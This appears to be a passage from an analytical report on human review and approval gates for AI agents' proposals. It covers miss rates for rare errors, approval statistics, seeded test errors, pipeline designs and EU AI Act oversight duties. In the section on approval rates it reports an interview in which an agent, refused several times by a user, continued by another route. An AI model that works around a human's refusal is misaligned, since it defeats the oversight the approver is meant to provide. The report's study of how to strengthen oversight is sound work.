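Reviewers may not realise how much they miss. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a controlled study in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. Participants were confident even while missing silent defects, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence that would expose a particular fault.

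Human review can also work well. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes drafted by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. Errors were common in those drafts, and clinicians have usually attended the appointments whose notes they check, unlike accounts clerks, who have rarely seen the delivery when they approve an invoice.

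Replies to patients are closer to customer service. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated error detector to compare 132 AI drafts that staff had used with 1,438 they had discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors and the discarded ones 0.69, so staff tended to pick the better drafts. But a few subtle errors were slightly more common in the drafts they used, including failing to recognise that a patient needed more urgent care.

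### Explanations and time pressure

An explanation helps a reviewer only if it makes the answer easier to check. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations increased over-reliance and other research in which they reduced it because verifying the answer took much less effort than solving the problem. For example, a reviewer can check a refund against a linked sentence of the policy in a few seconds, whereas a paragraph arguing that the refund is within policy is easy to believe and slow to test.

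Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues built an assistant of this kind for the Superior Court of Los Angeles County (*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, 2026). When a defendant in a debt case does not respond, the court can grant a default judgment, but staff must first verify that the claim meets more than a dozen legal requirements. The assistant gives a recommendation on each requirement it covers and highlights the supporting quotes and tables in the original filings. In a controlled study with 66 law students, those with the assistant were 6.0 per cent more accurate on the average requirement and 25.9 per cent faster. The gains were largest where students without it had to search long files. The study compared the assistant only with no assistant, so it does not separate the effect of the highlighting from that of the recommendations.

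The same team also examined how the court's approval gate performs without AI. They estimate that court attorneys spend about four minutes on a case, although the files average 55 pages. The team's own annotators took 14.1 minutes. The team audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4 per cent had defects that should have prevented it. A further 10 per cent had inconsistencies that should have reduced the amount, and 32 per cent needed amendments. The audit cannot show how many of these errors more time would have prevented, but it gives reason not to treat human approval as a perfect standard.

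Showing people alternative answers has had mixed results. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gave people an AI's top two answers to questions where its confidence was low. Accuracy rose by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on those it had answered incorrectly, though the smaller rise could be due to chance. Alternatives should help more when the list is complete, such as when a database holds exactly two customers with the same surname.

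### Why rare errors are easy to miss

People miss more errors when errors are rare. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analyses an experiment in which students sorted pictures of blood cells into cancerous and normal ones. When 10 per cent of the cells were cancerous, the students missed an average of 51.1 per cent of the cancerous cells, even though they knew the proportion in advance. They missed a smaller share when cancerous cells were more common.

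Taking a majority vote made this worse. If each person catches a fraction p of the cancerous cells, and their judgements are independent, a majority of three catches

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

With p at 48.9 per cent, this gives 48.4 per cent. Many firms instead require two approvals, so either person can stop a payment. Two independent approvers with that miss rate would both miss only 26 per cent of the errors. In practice they would miss more, because the rarity of errors biases both in the same direction, and each may assume the other has looked carefully.

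### A day at the gate

In an illustrative example, agents make 1,000 proposals a day, of which 20 are wrong. The firm can have staff review every proposal carefully, review every proposal quickly, or carefully review only the 150 with the lowest confidence scores, which contain 12 of the 20 errors.

| | Careful review of all | Quick review of all | Careful review of 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per proposal (seconds) | 45 | 10 | 45 |
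| Total reviewing time (hours) | 12.5 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Share of errors caught among proposals reviewed (%) | 60 | 20 | 60 |
| Wrong proposals stopped | 12 | 4 | About 7 |
| Wrong proposals that take effect | 8 | 16 | About 13 |

Careful review of every proposal stops eight more errors than quick review but takes almost ten hours longer, or about 73 minutes for each extra error. The extra time is worth paying for if an average error costs the firm more than 73 minutes of a reviewer's pay. Reviewing only the doubtful proposals takes much less time per error found, but eight wrong proposals go through without human review.

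*Counting the Bandages* (2026) makes a similar calculation for drafts containing nine figures. Looking up one figure takes 3 minutes, and an undetected error takes up 10 hours. Checking all nine takes 27 minutes, which saves time on average if more than 4.5 per cent of drafts (27 minutes out of 600) contain an error. In a test with an AI reviewer, one lookup caught 32 per cent of planted errors, three caught 48 per cent and nine caught them all. The first lookup was the most productive, so when errors are rare, one well-chosen lookup can be a better use of time than either a full review or none. The test used only 25 faulty drafts for each number of lookups and no human reviewers.

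### What approval rates reveal

Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, according to Anthropic, which earlier reported 93 per cent. This does not prove that they are careless, since even a perfect reviewer would approve 98 per cent of the proposals in the illustrative example. A reviewer who caught only a fifth of the errors would approve 99.6 per cent, so a firm cannot judge its approvers by their approval rate unless it knows how many proposals were wrong.

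The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code presents before it starts a task. They see fewer plans than permission prompts, and a plan describes the whole task, so they may read it more carefully. They may also have more reasons to want a plan changed. Interviews in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest that software practitioners may approve repeated requests out of habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, not because they trust the agent more. One interviewee refused several requests, but the agent continued by another route.

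Approval is not always so automatic. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals in New York used only 19.4 per cent of the replies that an AI drafted for them. The software also wrote drafts for the many messages that received no reply, which lowered the rate and gave staff more to read. But ignoring a draft is easier than refusing a permission request, because a refusal can hold up the whole task.

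### When passed checks shorten the review

*MADP* (Gosmar and Zenezini, 2026) describes an invoice pipeline put into operation by Tesisquare, a software company where Gosmar is head of AI. The pipeline sends a document to a human reviewer if the document fails a rule check or the confidence score is below a threshold, typically 80 to 90 per cent. The reviewer sees the original beside the extracted values, with doubtful fields highlighted. Review takes about 45 seconds, compared with about 120 seconds to process an invoice by hand.

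Part of the saving comes from rule checks. If the net amount and tax add up to the total, or the invoice date precedes the due date, the software raises its confidence in those fields to near certainty. When a document meets the thresholds, the reviewer can confirm the whole record without inspecting each field.

This works well for garbled values but can make valid-but-wrong errors harder to find. Suppose an invoice dated 1 March is due on 3 April, and the model records the due date as 4 March. The dates are in the right order, so the check passes and confidence in the wrong date rises, which gives the reviewer less reason to look at it. A firm could limit the effect by treating a passed check as evidence only of what it tests, which here is the order of the dates and not whether either is correct.

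In a test on 100 invoices and similar documents, the pipeline got 92.5 per cent entirely right without human help and 98.5 per cent with it. People evidently corrected many errors, though some of the gain may have come from prompt improvements based on their corrections. Gosmar and Zenezini do not report which types of error remained. They also project, but did not measure, a fall in staffing of about 70 per cent at 100,000 invoices a year, with people reviewing 15 per cent of them. At 45 seconds each, the reviews would take less than 190 hours a year, yet the projection assigns five full-time employees to the work.

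Human approvals can also reduce later review. *GUIDE* (Dalmia, Thoppanahalli and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that extracts rules from companies' guideline documents. The system approved 71.4 per cent of 3,896 rules automatically and sent the rest to people. When a reviewer approves a rule without editing it, the system uses that approval to calibrate its scoring, which is intended to reduce the number of rules people have to review. If the reviewer didn't read the rule, the system is calibrating its scoring on a rule that nobody checked.

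A Portuguese programme that reimburses people for energy-saving home improvements uses software to show reviewers which items they can skip. The system, described in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025), uses GPT-4o to read the supporting documents for about 80,000 applications. It then compares the results with the applicants' entries and labels each item "No Verification Needed" or "Manual Check". In a test of 200 applications, 76 per cent of the verifications needed no human intervention.

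That figure includes some errors that the researchers considered obvious, such as a misplaced digit, but a reviewer still has to read the line to catch them. They report that the system rarely missed a real discrepancy. Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20 per cent, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8 to 20.4 per cent. This suggests that quality did not suffer, although there was no control group and other things may have changed.

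The same team also used GPT-4o to summarise companies' applications for export funding. In 50 older cases, where reviewers had worked without AI, the similarity between their summaries and the model's was 0.77 on a scale where identical texts score 1. In 11 cases where reviewers could see the model's summary, it was 0.99. Marques and colleagues treat this as useful standardisation, but one would also expect a score this high if reviewers accepted the summaries almost unchanged. The score does not show whether the summaries were good or whether reviewers read them.

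### Designing a better gate

An approval should cover one specific action. European payment rules tie the code that a payer enters to the amount and the payee. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) argues that approvals of agents' actions should be just as specific. *Comparative Framework Analysis for Enterprise Generative AI Applications* (Grynets, Pochernina and colleagues, 2026) notes that a request may wait hours or days for approval. It recommends linking each action to the person and the state of the approval, and preventing a repeated message from causing a second payment. The firm should also validate the action again just before it runs, because the order may have changed since the approval. These measures ensure that the firm does what the approver approved, but they do not help the approver notice a mistake.

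Independent re-entry does help with that. A second person enters the account number or amount from the original without seeing the model's version, and software compares the two. In the pooled clinical data, double entry roughly halved the error rate. A quicker alternative is to ask approvers for their own decision before showing them the model's. This reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*, but it may also make approvers ignore good advice. The experts in *EduPanel* revised only 17 per cent of their ratings where the AI was correct and 21 per cent where the researchers had falsified its output. Both methods take extra time, so they suit large payments and new bank accounts better than routine refunds.

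Seeded errors are known mistakes that a firm mixes in with real proposals and blocks from taking effect. Epping and colleagues tested a similar idea in a field experiment on a medical labelling platform. One in five ordinary images showed a cancerous cell. The platform mixed in test images and told people whether they had labelled these correctly. People missed fewer cancerous cells in the ordinary images when half the test images showed one than when a fifth did.

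Seeding also lets a firm measure how many errors its approvers catch. If they stop 60 of 100 seeded errors, their true catch rate for such errors is probably between 50 and 70 per cent. The seeded errors need to resemble real ones, though, because catch rates can vary with the type of error. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study would have scored very well on a test seeded with misspelt values but poorly on one seeded with misapplied definitions.

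Random sampling can reveal errors that the firm did not think to plant. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated the review of food-assistance payments in the United States. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could detect, reviewing only its flags brought 17 jurisdictions to their target, and adding ordinary reviews raised that number to 25. Even when the AI flagged every error it could detect, adding ordinary reviews raised the number from 21 to 27, because the AI could not detect some types of error. These results depend on assumed detection rates, but any firm that reviews only flagged items will miss the errors its AI cannot detect.

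Requiring approval only for actions that are high in value or hard to reverse reduces the number of approvals, which may leave people more attention for those that remain. Claude Code edits files within a project without sending the changes to its automated checker, because users can review them through version control. It sends most other actions to the checker, which is meant to block those that are irreversible, destructive or directed outside the user's own systems. A shop could let an agent move deliveries but require approval before it pays a new bank account. It would also need a limit on the daily total, because a hundred wrong refunds could each fall below the limit for a single refund.

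An undo period lets the firm reverse an action, but only if someone notices the error in time. A customer will complain about a sofa that does not arrive but may not report an undeserved refund. There is little direct evidence on how well undo periods work. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts should show whether users can recover from an action, but does not test this.

### Article 14 and the question of blame

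Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. It also requires that overseers remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on a system's output (*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, 2026). Most invoice readers and refund agents would fall outside the high-risk category. The Act originally set most high-risk duties to start in August 2026, but the provisional agreement of May 2026 would postpone some of them, so a firm has to check which date applies to its system.

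Critics argue that such duties can shift blame without improving detection. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites two well-known works on the subject. In *Moral crumple zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator to the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash, because the operator takes the blame for failures of a system they had little control over. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green argues that people often cannot provide the oversight these policies assume, so the policies can make a flawed system seem safe. An experiment by Green and Chen, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes, gives some support to this view. Participants who saw an algorithm's risk score when deciding pretrial cases were no more accurate than those who did not.

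Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard if the approver has ten seconds and a one-line prompt. Defenders of Article 14 can reply that it covers the design of the system as well as the person overseeing it, and that people do better with suitable tools, as the law students did. A named approver also gives customers someone who can reconsider a decision. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls oversight a problem of organisational design first and interface design second, which makes managers responsible for it.

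The critics are right about approval gates whose performance nobody measures. If approvers catch 20 per cent of the errors the firm plants as a test, the firm knows it needs to give them more time, better evidence or fewer requests. Without such a test, it cannot tell whether an approver who let a wrong payment through was careless or had an impossible job.
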